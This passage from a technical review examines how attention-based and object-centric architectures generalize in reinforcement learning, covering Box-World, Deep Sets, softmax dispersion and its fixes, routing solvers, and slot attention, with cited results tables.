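| 10 boxes | over 88% | 0% |
| New key-lock pairings | 97% | 13% |

### One level by hand

Suppose a room contains a loose red key and four boxes.

| Box | Lock | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | blue key |
| 2 | blue | green key |
| 3 | blue | yellow key |
| 4 | green | gem |

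*Logic and the 2-Simplicial Transformer* (2019), which reimplements Box-World, defines solution length as the number of locked boxes on the path, including the one with the gem. Here the length is three (boxes 1, 2 and 4). The agent has only one real decision, when it holds the blue key and can open either box 2 or box 3. Box 3 is a dead end because its yellow key opens nothing.

A single learned comparison is enough to make this decision. Suppose attention gives a score of 5 when a key in one place matches a lock in another, and 0 otherwise. For the blue key, the scores for the four locks are 0, 5, 5 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of about 0.003, 0.497, 0.497 and 0.003, so boxes 2 and 3 are the options. The same comparison applies to the keys inside those boxes. The green key in box 2 matches the lock on box 4, which holds the gem. Box 4 therefore gets a weight of 0.98, and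 box 2 receives a description drawn almost entirely from it. The yellow key in box 3 matches no lock, so box 3 receives an even blend of all four boxes. The perceptron that follows can learn to tell these two results apart.

The comparison only checks whether colours match, so it should also work for a pairing that was never on the path to a gem. It should work for longer levels too, because they mostly repeat the same decision. Each time the agent opens a box, the next image has one fewer locked box, so a ten-box level eventually becomes a four-box one. To recognize a dead end, the agent only has to look ahead by the length of that dead end. This is consistent with the training results, where a single attention block was enough for dead ends one box long, but dead ends of three boxes required more.

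Box-World's longer levels may be a milder test than they seem. If their dead ends are no longer than in training, a level with ten boxes on the solution path requires more decisions but no deeper planning. The room is still 12 by 12, so attention compares the same number of cells. A training level with four boxes on the path and four three-box dead ends already contains 16 boxes. Box-World therefore doesn't show how well attention works when the number of items grows and its weights spread more thinly.

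*A Study of Compositional Generalization in Neural Models* (2020) shows that the problem is much harder without an environment that opens the boxes. It turned a simplified Box-World into an image classification task, where a network must recognize in one pass whether a path leads to the gem. After training on paths of length 1 and 2, most models did poorly even on length 3. A relational model called WReN did best, but its results were close to random guessing.

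The attention weights of Zambaldi and colleagues' trained agent suggest that it learned something like the comparison above. In one head, each key attended mostly to the locks it could open. However, a key and its lock are the same colour in the image, so they may get a high attention score simply because their descriptions are similar. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis with arbitrary codes in place of colours, and keys still attended to the matching locks. The check did not cover the transfer scores, which may still depend on the key and lock sharing a colour in the input.

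### Did the control agent fail to generalize, or fail to learn?

A rough calculation suggests that poor learning in training does not fully explain the control agent's collapse on longer levels. Suppose an agent handles each box correctly with the same probability $p$, and the four training lengths are equally common. The control failed at least a quarter of the training levels. An average success rate of 75% would imply that $p$ is about 0.89, which predicts success on about 49% of six-box levels and 30% of ten-box levels. The control solved 5% and 0%. The relational agent's 98% in training implies that $p$ is about 0.992, which predicts 92% on ten boxes, roughly in line with its score of over 88%.

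Accumulated small errors therefore don't explain the control's collapse at six boxes, but the control may already have been failing at four boxes during training. An agent that solved every training level with up to three boxes and none with four would also average 75%, so an average over all the training lengths can't rule this out.

The test with new pairings avoids the problem of length, but those pairings always led to dead ends in training, so an agent could do well during training by avoiding them on sight. The control's 13% may partly reflect this habit rather than an inability to match colours. The relational agent could have picked up the same habit from the same levels, but it scored 97%.

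A fairer comparison would use a control that had learned the training task equally well. Zambaldi and colleagues came close to this in seven mini-games from the strategy game StarCraft II, where their control agent scored within 5% of the relational agent in six. In the seventh, a combat game called *Defeat Zerglings and Banelings*, the relational agent scored 736 and the control 602. The control scored higher in *Collect Minerals and Gas*, by 5,055 to 4,906, although Zambaldi and colleagues describe the relational agent as equal or better in every game. They attribute both agents' large lead over earlier ones partly to better training and tuning.

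Zambaldi and colleagues also tested generalization in StarCraft. Agents that had learned to collect minerals with two marines had to collect them with one to ten. The best relational run transferred better to five marines than the best control run, but results varied widely between runs and the advantage shrank in larger networks. They concluded that the effect needed more study. So the two architectures, which had learned this game about equally well, no longer differed clearly in how they generalized.

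### Is it attention, or just sharing weights?

Zhou, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control*, compared attention with an ordinary perceptron and with Deep Sets, which applies one function to every entity and sums the results. Their policies controlled a simulated robot arm that pushed cubes to target positions and flipped switches. The simulator supplied every object's position, so the policies didn't have to find objects in an image. Zhou and colleagues prove that the optimal policy for such tasks doesn't depend on the order of the objects. Deep Sets and attention without position codes have this symmetry built in.

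Zhou and colleagues trained policies on three objects and tested them on one to six. The perceptron never learned to push three cubes. It learned to flip three switches and performed reasonably well with fewer, but it failed completely with more. This failure was almost inevitable. A perceptron has a fixed input length, so during training the researchers filled the places for the fourth, fifth and sixth switches with zeros. A weight attached to an input that is always zero receives no training signal and keeps its random starting value, so the network processes the description of a fourth switch through untrained weights.

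Deep Sets and attention both did well with larger numbers of objects, often matching or beating a hand-designed controller that handled one object at a time. Deep Sets did better than attention in most of these tests. Attention did badly with a single object, perhaps because the softmax must give a lone object a weight of 1, whereas in training each object's result was a blend of three.

The simplicity of the Deep Sets policy may explain why it extrapolated so well. Zhou and colleagues used a single linear layer after the sum, followed by a $\tanh$ that keeps the action within bounds. If $y_i$ describes the arm, object $i$ and that object's target, the action is

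$$a = \tanh\Big(W\sum_i \phi(y_i) + b\Big) = \tanh\Big(\sum_i W\phi(y_i) + b\Big)$$

Each object thus makes its own contribution to the arm's movement. If objects already in place contribute almost nothing, adding more of them does little harm. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the linear layer with a two-layer perceptron, the policy did better with the three cubes used in training but worse with five or six. With more cubes, the nonlinear perceptron has to extrapolate, which is the weakness of sums described earlier.

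Attention has an advantage when objects affect one another. In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues turned off collisions between cubes to make training easier. With collisions on, success rates fell by about 15% for all methods, and attention often beat Deep Sets. Attention also did well when the policy had to combine skills it had learned separately. The training tasks were pushing two cubes and stacking one cube on another, and the test was to push one cube into place and then stack the other on it. The attention policy succeeded 60% of the time. The perceptron succeeded 5% of the time, although it had averaged over 35% on both training tasks.

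Sharing weights across objects also helped when goals were given in language. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, trained agents in scenes with three objects, using goals such as "grasp red cat". The test goals combined familiar words in new ways. A policy that applied the same network to each object and summed the results succeeded on 51% of them, compared with 17% for a network that took in the whole scene at once. When the agents could also invent practice goals by swapping words in sentences they knew, the first policy's success rate rose to 76%, but the second's did not improve, at 15%.

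On one of those test goals, a behaviour carried over imperfectly. The agents had learned to make animals grow by bringing them food or water, but had never been told that plants could grow too. When asked to grow a plant, they brought food about as often as water, as they would for an animal, although only water works. The weight sharing helped them apply a familiar skill to a new object, but they needed practice to learn that food doesn't make plants grow.

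### Does it help to specify which entities interact?

Attention lets every entity interact with every other. If a designer already knows which entities are connected, it seems sensible to build those connections into the model. Several earlier systems did this for simulated robots with different numbers of limbs. Each limb was a node, an edge linked any two limbs that were joined, and a single trained message-passing policy controlled all the robots. The systems' designers credited the results partly to the match between the graph and the robot's body.

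*My Body Is a Cage* (Kurin et al., 2020) tested this explanation by changing the edges of the body graph. In the Shared Modular Policies system, a star graph, in which every limb connects directly to one central node, performed as well as the true body graph, while a graph that joined the limbs in a line did worse. In another system, NerveNet, all three graphs performed about equally, with the star slightly ahead. The gains therefore did not come from the true edges.

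Kurin and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of passing information through a correct graph outweighs any benefit from using it. A signal from one foot to the other has to travel up one leg and down the other, and the network must learn to preserve it at every step. In a star-shaped graph, the signal needs at most two steps. They then built Amorpheus, a transformer in which every limb can attend to every other directly, and it clearly outperformed Shared Modular Policies on nearly all their sets of training robots. Amorpheus still had information about the body, since each limb's input included its type and its position relative to the torso, but it did not restrict which limbs could communicate.

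Most of these results are for robots that the policies had trained on. Kurin and colleagues also tested seven new robots without further training, with three runs of each method. Amorpheus had the higher average on five, including 2,717 against 328 on one humanoid. Shared Modular Policies did better on the other two, both cheetah-like, with 6,019 against 5,082 on one. Results often varied widely between runs. On one walker, Amorpheus averaged 1,171 with a standard error of 833. The experiment is good evidence that attention made one policy easier to train across many bodies, but only weak evidence that attention helps the policy generalize to new ones.

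*Building2Building* (2026) trained a variant of Amorpheus to control four types of building, which differ in their sensors and controls, and tested it on 20 unseen buildings. The variant beat a simple reactive controller on some of them.

### Attending to fewer things

When every entity can interact with every other, a network can pick up irrelevant details anywhere in the image, such as a background pattern that happens to identify a training level. One remedy is to train the network to ignore most of its input. But if the choice of what to ignore depends on the whole image, that choice may also be wrong when the image is unfamiliar.

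Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, make this decision separately for each pair of cells. For cells $i$ and $j$ in a given layer, the network draws a mask value $M_{ij}$ that is 1, which keeps the connection, with probability

$$\sigma\big(q_i \cdot k_j + \beta\big)$$

and 0 otherwise. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, $q_i$ and $k_j$ are learned projections of the two cells, and $\beta$ sets how many connections are open at the start of training. An extra term in the training loss pushes the share of open paths from input to output towards a target, usually 5%. In the first layer, each mask value depends on only two cells, so a change elsewhere in the image cannot affect it. Later layers can draw on more of the image, but only through the connections that remain open.

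The method was tested on ten Procgen games, with the standard 200 training levels and ten runs per game. The table gives average scores for six of the games, first on training levels and then on unseen levels.

| Game | Convolutional network | Plain attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 9.7 → 2.4 | 14.4 → 11.3 | 26.5 → 21.6 |
| Dodgeball | 6.9 → 2.2 | 5.3 → 3.9 | 13.2 → 11.0 |
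| Chaser | 7.8 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 2.7 | 9.3 → 8.7 |
| Starpilot | 44.7 → 42.6 | 37.3 → 36.7 | 48.6 → 46.4 |
| CoinRun | 9.8 → 8.9 | 9.7 → 8.4 | 9.5 → 8.8 |
| Maze | 9.3 → 4.7 | 5.8 → 4.9 | 9.8 → 5.4 |

Plain attention is not reliably better than a convolutional network. On unseen levels, its average score was higher in seven of the ten games, though only slightly in Maze, and lower in CoinRun, Starpilot and Chaser. Sparse attention beat plain attention on unseen levels in all ten games, but masking the image before it reached the attention network gave lower scores than plain attention in six.

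Most of the advantage of sparse attention, which Horsch and colleagues present as a way to improve generalization, was already present in training. It scored higher than plain attention on the training levels of nine games, though by a negligible margin in one, and the gap between training and unseen levels was larger in eight. It retained a larger share of its training score than plain attention in six games and a smaller share in four. In Maze, where a good policy needs to see most of the image, it scored far higher on the training levels but only about half a point higher on unseen ones. CoinRun is the only game in which it did worse in training and better on unseen levels, and both differences are small. The results are good evidence that ignoring most connections helps attention learn these games, and more mixed evidence that it helps the agent generalize to new levels.

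A planning agent provides a cleaner comparison because the versions with and without a limit on attention did equally well in training. *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the agent, which considers only a few entities at each step of a plan. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) gives a fuller account of the experiments. The agent learns a model of its actions' effects and uses it to search through possible futures before it moves. In the main experiments, the world is an 8-by-8 grid with lava to avoid and a goal to reach, and each of the 64 cells is an entity.

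To predict the result of an action, the agent first selects a small number of cells, typically eight, using attention that depends on the action. It predicts how those cells will change and copies the changes back into the full description of the grid. The rest of the grid can influence the prediction only through this small set. In one example, a trained agent attended to the lava in front of it when considering a step forward. When it considered turning on the spot, which affects no other cell, its attention was more or less random.

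Zhao trained the agents on a new random layout in every episode, always with the start on the left or right edge and the goal on the opposite side. The tests moved the start to the top or bottom edge and varied the amount of lava. In training, the agent with the bottleneck, the same agent without it and an agent that didn't plan reached similar, near-optimal success over 20 runs. In the tests, the agent with the bottleneck did best. Bottlenecks of 4 and 8 cells worked better than 2 or 16, but all four sizes beat no bottleneck. An agent that compressed the grid into one vector instead of a set of entities did badly even in training, although it could learn a single fixed layout.

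Success on the new layouts generally fell as the grid grew from 6 by 6 to 10 by 10, but it fell more slowly with the bottleneck. Zhao presents this as a test of how the method scales with the number of entities. It does not test whether an agent trained on a small grid can succeed on a larger one.

Since the agents were equally good in training, the difference on new layouts is hard to attribute to a poorly learned task, but it may not be entirely due to the architecture either. The agents with a bottleneck also trained on an extra task, inferring from the selected cells which action had been taken, and this improved their success on new layouts, especially with small bottlenecks. The search method also affected success on new layouts. Exploring possible futures at random worked much better than starting with those the agent estimated to be most valuable, perhaps because its estimates were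 less reliable there.

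## Why does attention blur as the number of items grows?

Attention blurs because the softmax gives every item some weight and the weights add up to one. If the scores stay within a fixed range, each new item takes weight from the relevant item, even when the relevant item still has the highest score. Experiments in Box-World did not test this because the number of cells was fixed.

### The dispersion lemma

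Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove this in a few lines. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the scores of $n$ items, all between two constants $m$ and $M$. Let $\theta$ be the temperature, a positive number that divides every score before the softmax and equals 1 in ordinary attention. The weight of item $k$ is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\theta}}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} e^{z_l/\theta}}$$

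The numerator is at most $e^{M/\theta}$, and each of the $n$ terms in the denominator is at least $e^{m/\theta}$. Dividing one by the other gives an upper limit on the weight, and swapping $m$ and $M$ gives a lower limit. With $\delta = M - m$ for the spread of the scores,

$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta/\theta} \le \alpha_k \le \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\theta}$$

Since $\delta$ and $\theta$ do not depend on $n$, every weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, including that of the highest-scoring item.

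Suppose the target's score is 5 higher than that of every other item in a set of $n$. At a softmax temperature of 1, the target's attention weight is $e^5/(e^5 + n - 1)$, which is about 0.91 for 16 items, 0.37 for 256 and 0.035 for 4,096. To keep a weight of 0.91 among 4,096 items, the target would need a lead of about 10.6. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of $n$, but training on 16 items does not push the network to produce a lead that large.

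At 4,096 items, 96.5% of attention's output is an average over the other items, whereas the later layers were trained on outputs that were mostly the target. A later layer could still amplify the faint signal, so a low weight on the target doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong. Experiments are needed to measure how much harm this does.

Veličković and colleagues trained a network with a single attention head on sets of at most 16 items. Each item had a priority and one of ten classes, and the network had to predict the class of the item with the highest priority. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 89.7% on sets of 128, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Guessing would give 10%. The priorities came from the same range throughout, so only the number of items changed.

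### Does this happen in every transformer?

The lemma assumes that the scores are bounded. Veličković and colleagues also prove that this assumption holds in any transformer that builds its scores from continuous feedforward layers and softmax attention, as long as each input item comes from a finite set of possible values, such as a fixed vocabulary of words. A finite set of vectors fits inside a bounded region. A continuous feedforward layer maps such a region (if it includes its boundary) to another one, and attention produces weighted averages, which cannot leave the region that contains the vectors being averaged. The queries and keys therefore stay bounded at any input size, and so do their dot products. For any threshold $\varepsilon$, all the weights in a head that attends to every item fall below $\varepsilon$ once

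$$n > \frac{e^{\delta/\theta}}{\varepsilon}$$

The proof requires only the bounded region, so it also covers objects with continuous positions inside a fixed room, but not a world whose coordinates grow as the world gets larger.

Under the theorem, dispersion must happen eventually, but the number of items it takes depends very strongly on the spread $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues measured this spread in Gemma 2B, a small language model, while it processed a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average over its heads was 5.69, and the largest value was 14.78. At a spread of 5.69, no weight can exceed 0.1 once there are more than about 3,000 items, while at 14.78 the same limit applies only beyond about 26 million. Some heads may therefore stay sharp at any size that matters in practice.

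The theorem also doesn't apply to networks that attend only to a fixed number of nearby items, or to those whose weights don't have to add up to one. Deep Sets is an example of the second kind, but its sums grow with the number of items, which causes the extrapolation problem described earlier.

### Sharpening the softmax

Lowering the temperature sharpens the attention weights, and at zero the item with the highest score gets all the weight. But setting the temperature to zero after training is risky. Veličković and colleagues show that a head can produce widely spread scores only if its weight matrices or input vectors are large. They argue that large weight matrices encourage overfitting, which makes the wrong item more likely to have the highest score in a larger set. A zero temperature would then give that item all the weight.

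In their compromise, adaptive temperature, the network first computes the attention weights as usual. It measures how spread out they are by their entropy, $H = -\sum_k \alpha_k \ln \alpha_k$, which is zero when one item has all the weight and $\ln n$ when all $n$ items have equal weight. A formula fitted in advance converts the entropy into a temperature no higher than 1, and the network recomputes the weights at that temperature. To fit the formula, the researchers collected cases where the correct item did not have the highest score and, for each case, found the temperature that gave the correct item the most weight.

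Accuracy on the maximum task improved consistently but only slightly, from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 22.6% to 24.9% at 4,096. Using the same formula in Gemma 2B without retraining did not work well on textbook algorithms written out as text. In that text, one number often spans several tokens, and attention shouldn't focus on only one of them. When the model also used adaptive temperature during fine-tuning, it did better on nearly all thirty algorithms.

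A simpler repair uses only the number of items. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every score by $s \ln n$, where $s$ is a learned constant:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{(s \ln n) z_k}}{\sum_{l} e^{(s \ln n) z_l}} = \frac{n^{s z_k}}{\sum_{l} n^{s z_l}}$$

If the target leads all the others by $g$, its weight becomes $n^{sg}/(n^{sg} + n - 1)$. The numerator now grows with $n$ too, and when $g$ is greater than $1/s$ it outgrows the number of competitors, so the weight approaches 1. The weight still approaches 0 when $g$ is smaller. The table shows both cases with $s = 1/\ln 16$, which leaves the weights for 16 items unchanged and sets the threshold for $g$ at about 2.8.

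| Items | Lead of 5, ordinary softmax | Lead of 5, scaled | Lead of 2, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 256 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| 4,096 | 0.035 | 0.999 | 0.09 |

When Nakanishi let a language model learn a separate multiplier for each context length up to 1,024 tokens, the learned values also closely followed a logarithmic curve. In a retrieval test, models had to recall a seven-digit number mentioned once in a long text. The model with scaled attention did this fairly accurately in texts about ten times longer than its training sequences, whereas the ordinary model failed beyond short texts. Position encoding may explain part of that difference, because Nakanishi changed one of its settings in all the models before the test, and the ordinary model then did worse even on short texts. Switching to scaled attention after training helped much less than training with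 it from the start.

Sharper attention can also be harmful. In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to judge whether statements such as "every number in the sequence is positive" were true, using numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The models handled much longer sequences, but when a sequence contained one unusually large number, such as 70, that number received nearly all the attention, and the model based its answer for the whole sequence on it. Multiplying the attention scores by a larger factor would make this failure worse. An agent that has to check every object in a room for danger could have the same problem if one object has an extreme feature.

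### Reading attention at zero temperature

Mohsenvand (2026) argues in *Attention at Absolute Zero* that dispersion is one of three ways soft attention fails as inputs grow, and tests each failure on a task that isolates it.

One experiment tested dispersion, the spreading of attention as items are added, with the card game SET. The network had to decide whether two cards on the table completed a set with a card in hand. Its attention weights were set by hand to rule out learning error. With a temperature tuned for tables of 8 cards, the network began to fail at 48 cards, and with one tuned for 32, it began to fail at 256. When the temperature was lowered as the logarithm of the number of competing pairs grew, the network was right on every table up to the largest size, 364 cards. Trained versions behaved similarly. After training on 8 cards, they were right on 72.0% of tables with 364 cards,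 but the same weights at zero temperature were right on 99.8%.

The second failure is that the network can misrank items whose priorities are close. Mohsenvand retrained the network from the maximum task and found that its scores depended slightly on an item's class as well as its priority. The differences between classes were equivalent to 1.9 to 6.0 thousandths of the priority range. With 16 random priorities, the top two are on average about 59 thousandths apart, so the error rarely matters. With 4,096, they are about 0.24 thousandths apart, and the class often decides which item wins. Setting the temperature to zero can't correct this, and at 4,096 items it raised these networks' accuracy only from 17.6% to 36.3%. Mohsenvand's networks did worse than the published ones, so these figures are better evidence of the cause than of how accurate softmax attention can be.

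The third failure, carried error, affects networks that repeat a computation and pass a vector of real numbers from one loop to the next. One such network learned depth-first search, which explores a graph by following each path to its end before backing up. At the depths it had trained on, the correct answer scored about 15 points higher than the best wrong answer. Deeper in the graph, this margin fell to between −0.6 and 4.4, where a negative margin means the network chose a wrong answer.

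Mohsenvand's layer has a remedy for each failure. It keeps a state for every ordered pair of items $(i, j)$ and considers every other item $k$ as a possible link between them, much as a town $k$ might lie on a route from $i$ to $j$. One learned yes-or-no test $A$ examines the pair $(i, k)$ and another, $B$, examines $(k, j)$. The layer counts the items that pass both:

$$N(i,j) = \sum_{k} A(i,k)\,B(k,j)$$

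This count stays an exact whole number as items are added, so attention does not disperse. The layer then compares two such counts and passes on only whether one is larger and whether they are equal. Numbers in the input, such as priorities, also enter only through comparisons, which removes the small learned offsets. At every loop the layer rebuilds its state from the original input and these yes-or-no results, so no real-valued error can build up. A yes-or-no test has no useful gradient, so training computes the answer with the exact test and adjusts the weights with the slope of a smooth curve.

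For the maximum task, a simpler version counts how many rivals outrank each item and picks the item with the lowest count. After training on sets of 5 to 16 items, it scored at least 99.95% in all ten training runs at every size tested, up to 16,384 items. Every error was on a set whose top two priorities were equal at the computer's numerical precision. The comparison at 4,096 items shows what each part contributes.

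| Network | Reading | Correct at 4,096 items |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention (Veličković and colleagues) | soft | 22.6% |
| Softmax attention (Mohsenvand's version) | soft | 17.6% |
| The same weights | zero temperature | 36.3% |
| Built-in comparisons, trained with a soft count | soft | 42% |
| The same weights | zero temperature | at least 99.96% |
| Built-in comparisons, trained at zero temperature | zero temperature | at least 99.95% |

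The soft count fails because small errors add up. The average amount each rival added to the count differed between classes by 0.0012 to 0.0027. Over 4,096 items, that amounts to an error of roughly 5 to 11 rivals, while the counts for the correct item and the runner-up differ by only one.

Neither zero temperature nor built-in comparisons is enough alone. But the winning network had an easier problem than the softmax network, because it was given which item in each pair had the higher priority and only had to learn to use that information. As with the built-in minimum in the shortest-path networks, the designer had supplied the step that is hardest to extrapolate. The best earlier published method, from work on sparse attention, reached 62.7% at this size, so the new result is a large improvement, though on a task that suits the new method.

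The full layer requires a lot of computation. A 12 by 12 grid has 144 entities, which form 20,736 ordered pairs, and checking every possible third entity for each pair takes nearly 3 million operations per count in every loop. Doubling the number of entities multiplies that work by eight.

The layer also cannot compute some things. It fails at string matching, which needs a running count, because it passes on comparisons and not counts. It stayed near chance at deciding whether two line segments cross, which depends on products of coordinates. It also cannot decide whether a system of parity equations has a solution, where each equation requires the sum of three 0-or-1 variables to be odd or even. Mohsenvand proves that no layer of this kind can do so without information about the items' positions, and the layer gave identical answers to solvable and unsolvable systems. It extrapolates very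 well on problems it can solve. It learned to decide whether two colours are enough to give connected nodes different colours on graphs of up to 32 nodes, and made no errors on graphs of 500.

### Do trained agents suffer from it?

The results so far come from retrieval, language and algorithm tasks, in which a network answers an input without acting in an environment. The closest evidence on agents comes from delivery routing. In *From Comparison to Selection*, Lassoued, Tertia and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, with a reward for shorter routes, to train policies that choose which customer a vehicle should visit next. Each policy attends to all the customers, so it can run on a map of any size.

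A policy trained on 20 customers and tested on 100 produced routes 5.23% longer than those of a policy trained on 100. Its probabilities for the next customer were also more spread out, with roughly twice the entropy throughout the route. This entropy is that of the action probabilities, not the attention weights. The greater spread also can't directly explain the longer routes, because the policies always took the most probable action at test time, and flattening a distribution doesn't change which action is most probable.

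Better evidence comes from an intervention. Lassoued and colleagues multiplied the attention scores by $\ln n / \ln 20$, the same correction as in the table of leads, without retraining. This sharpened attention and reduced the excess length by about a quarter, from 5.23% to 3.83%, which suggests that blurring does some harm. They identify two other causes of the loss. Customers are closer together when more of them share the same area, and the policy's summary of the map, an average over all the customers, becomes nearly the same for every large map. Dispersion also cannot explain why a policy trained on 100 customers produced routes 7.77% longer than the native policy's on maps of 20.

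The correction also helped in other routing experiments, but not in all of them. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Generalization of Neural Vehicle Routing Problem Solvers*, added it to three existing networks. When a single vehicle had to visit every point once, the correction reduced excess route length on larger maps by an average of 14.09%. When vehicles had limited capacity and had to return to a depot, it made results 3.54% worse on average. Two of the networks did worse on this task, but the third, which has the same design as Lassoued and colleagues' policy, improved by 9.44%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that sharper attention can make the network send vehicles back to the depot too often. In *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), the correction improved single-vehicle results by 33% to 46% on maps ten times larger than those used in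 training.

Larger maps may also contain more customers that are easily confused with the right choice. *Distance-aware Attention Reshaping* (2024) points out that new customers often appear close to the ones the policy should choose and get similarly high scores. The right customer's score is then no longer clearly above the rest, and sharpening the attention helps only if that customer still scores highest.

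No published study seems to have measured whether attention blurs as objects are added, and whether this reduces success, in agents that play games or control robots, though work on teams of agents or object manipulation may include such a measurement. The cube-pushing tests described earlier have too few objects to show much. A target with a lead of 5 has a weight of 0.99 among three objects and 0.97 among six, so dispersion is unlikely to explain why attention did worse than Deep Sets in those tests. Going from 10 objects to 100 would reduce the weight from 0.94 to 0.60, which might or might not change the agent's action. Since the logarithmic correction needs no retraining, researchers could apply it to an agent that fails in crowded scenes and see whether its success rate recovers.

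## When do object-centric representations help?

Object-centric representations help most when a task requires comparing objects, when lighting or textures change, and when training data or computing power is limited. They help less in crowded scenes and only a little when the rules of an environment change. Most of the agents described so far worked with image cells or with object lists from a simulator. An object-centric encoder is instead designed to find the objects in the pixels and describe each one with its own vector.

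### How slot attention works

The standard method is slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). An ordinary vision network first turns the image into $N$ feature vectors, roughly one per patch. Slot attention then sorts these features into a much smaller number of slots, $K$. One robot model described below reduces 196 patches to 10 slots.

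The slots start at random values, and the network updates them in repeated rounds. It computes a key $\kappa_i$ and a value $v_i$ from each feature and a query $q_k$ from each slot, all with $D$ entries. In the notation of *MetaSlot* (2025), slightly adapted, the share of feature $i$ that goes to slot $k$ is

$$A_{ik} = \frac{e^{\kappa_i \cdot q_k/\sqrt{D}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{\kappa_i \cdot q_l/\sqrt{D}}}$$

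Ordinary attention would normalize over the features, but this softmax runs over the slots. The shares of each patch add up to one, so one slot can gain a patch only if the others lose it. In this sense the slots compete. The network then averages the values for each slot, weighted by the shares:

$$\tilde{s}_k = \frac{\sum_i A_{ik} v_i}{\sum_i A_{ik}}$$

A gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, combines this average with the slot's old value, and the next round begins.

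Without its learned parts, the procedure is a soft version of k-means, which assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves every centre to the mean of its points and repeats. For example, if an image has two red patches with features $(3, 0)$ and two blue ones with features $(0, 3)$, the slots might start at $(1.6, 1.4)$ and $(1.4, 1.6)$. In the first round, the first slot gets 60% of each red patch and 40% of each blue one, which moves it to about $(1.8, 1.2)$. It gets 79% of each red patch in the second round and 98% in the third, so a small random difference between the slots' starting values grows into an almost clean division by colour. Slots that started at the same value would receive the same updates and never separate.

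Training has to make the groups correspond to objects, because nothing in these rounds requires it. During training, a decoder tries to rebuild the image from the slots alone. *FORLA* (2025) notes that, for complex photographs, recent models rebuild the features of a large pre-trained vision network instead of the pixels.

### Why slots should help, and what they assume

A single vector for a whole scene mixes all the objects, so a new arrangement of familiar objects may produce a vector unlike any from training. With slots, the same arrangement produces a new combination of familiar vectors. A policy that applies the same weights to every slot can then reuse what it has learned about each object. The number of slots is also fixed at $K$, so a policy that attends to them does not spread its attention over more items as the scene fills up. However, objects have to share slots once there are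 too many of them.

This argument applies to new combinations of objects, but not directly to new combinations of properties within one object. If the training scenes contained red cubes and blue spheres, the vector for a blue cube is new. Slot attention separates the cube from its surroundings, but not its colour from its shape. Some models also separate an object's properties. For example, *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides each object's description into constant properties, such as colour, and changing ones, such as position.

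Slot-based methods also assume that the designer can choose a suitable number of slots, $K$, and that the groups that help reconstruct an image are the ones that matter for the task. *SegDAC* (Brown and Berseth, 2025) avoids the first assumption by segmenting the image to get a variable number of object vectors. The second is harder to avoid because a reconstruction objective contains no information about the agent's task.

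### Slots in reinforcement learning

Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, compared slots with other representations on several tasks. Some encoders produced one vector for the whole image, others one per region, and others one per object. In each group, some encoders trained together with the policy, while others trained beforehand on a million images of randomly placed shapes. Each agent trained for 2 million steps, with three runs per method.

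The benefit of slots depended on the task. When the agent had to reach a blue square without touching other objects, nearly all the encoders succeeded more than 80% of the time, apart from the pre-trained single-vector ones. When it had to push the square to a target area, an ordinary convolutional network and SLATE, the best slot model, both succeeded roughly 80% of the time. Three other pre-trained object-centric encoders, including two versions of slot attention, failed this task.

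Slots had a clear advantage when the agent had to find the odd one out. The target could be a green square in one episode and a blue triangle in the next, so the agent had to compare the objects. SLATE succeeded 98% of the time, while agents that attended to image regions hardly learned the task. This is surprising because attention over image cells worked very well in Box-World. One possible reason is that every key and lock in Box-World is a single pixel, so a cell can correspond to an object, whereas these shapes were larger.

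Slots also helped when there were more objects. In the task of reaching the blue square, the convolutional network's success rate fell from 98.5% to 74.6% when there were six objects instead of four, but SLATE's only fell from 97.9% to 95%.

The out-of-distribution results were more mixed. The slot agents generally kept their performance with new numbers of objects, but so did the convolutional network on the reaching and pushing tasks. The table shows success rates on the odd-one-out task with one or both training shapes replaced by new ones.

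| Representation | Familiar shapes | One new shape | Two new shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True object list | 93% | 37% | 21% |
| SLATE | 95% | 56% | 45% |
| Slot attention | 94% | 74% | 57% |
| Slot attention, larger network | 93% | 82% | 57% |
| Several convolutional networks, trained with the policy | 50% | 49% | 53% |
| Pre-trained image patches | 22% | 20% | 26% |

The slot agents performed much worse on new shapes, though their performance fell less than that of the agent given the true object list. That list identified each shape by an index number, so a new shape had a number the policy had never learned to use. The comparison therefore shows that slots generalized better than this encoding, not that they were better than perfect perception. The performance of the agent with several convolutional networks hardly changed, and Yoon and colleagues suggest that it had learned to use colour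 alone. It was never very good at the task, but it did better than SLATE with two new shapes.

The other pre-trained encoders saw the same million images, so extra images don't explain the advantage of slots on the comparison tasks. But the content of those images mattered for shapes. In a related test, SLATE agents succeeded 66% of the time with shapes that were absent from policy training but had appeared in pre-training, compared with 53% for shapes absent from both. There was no such difference for colours.

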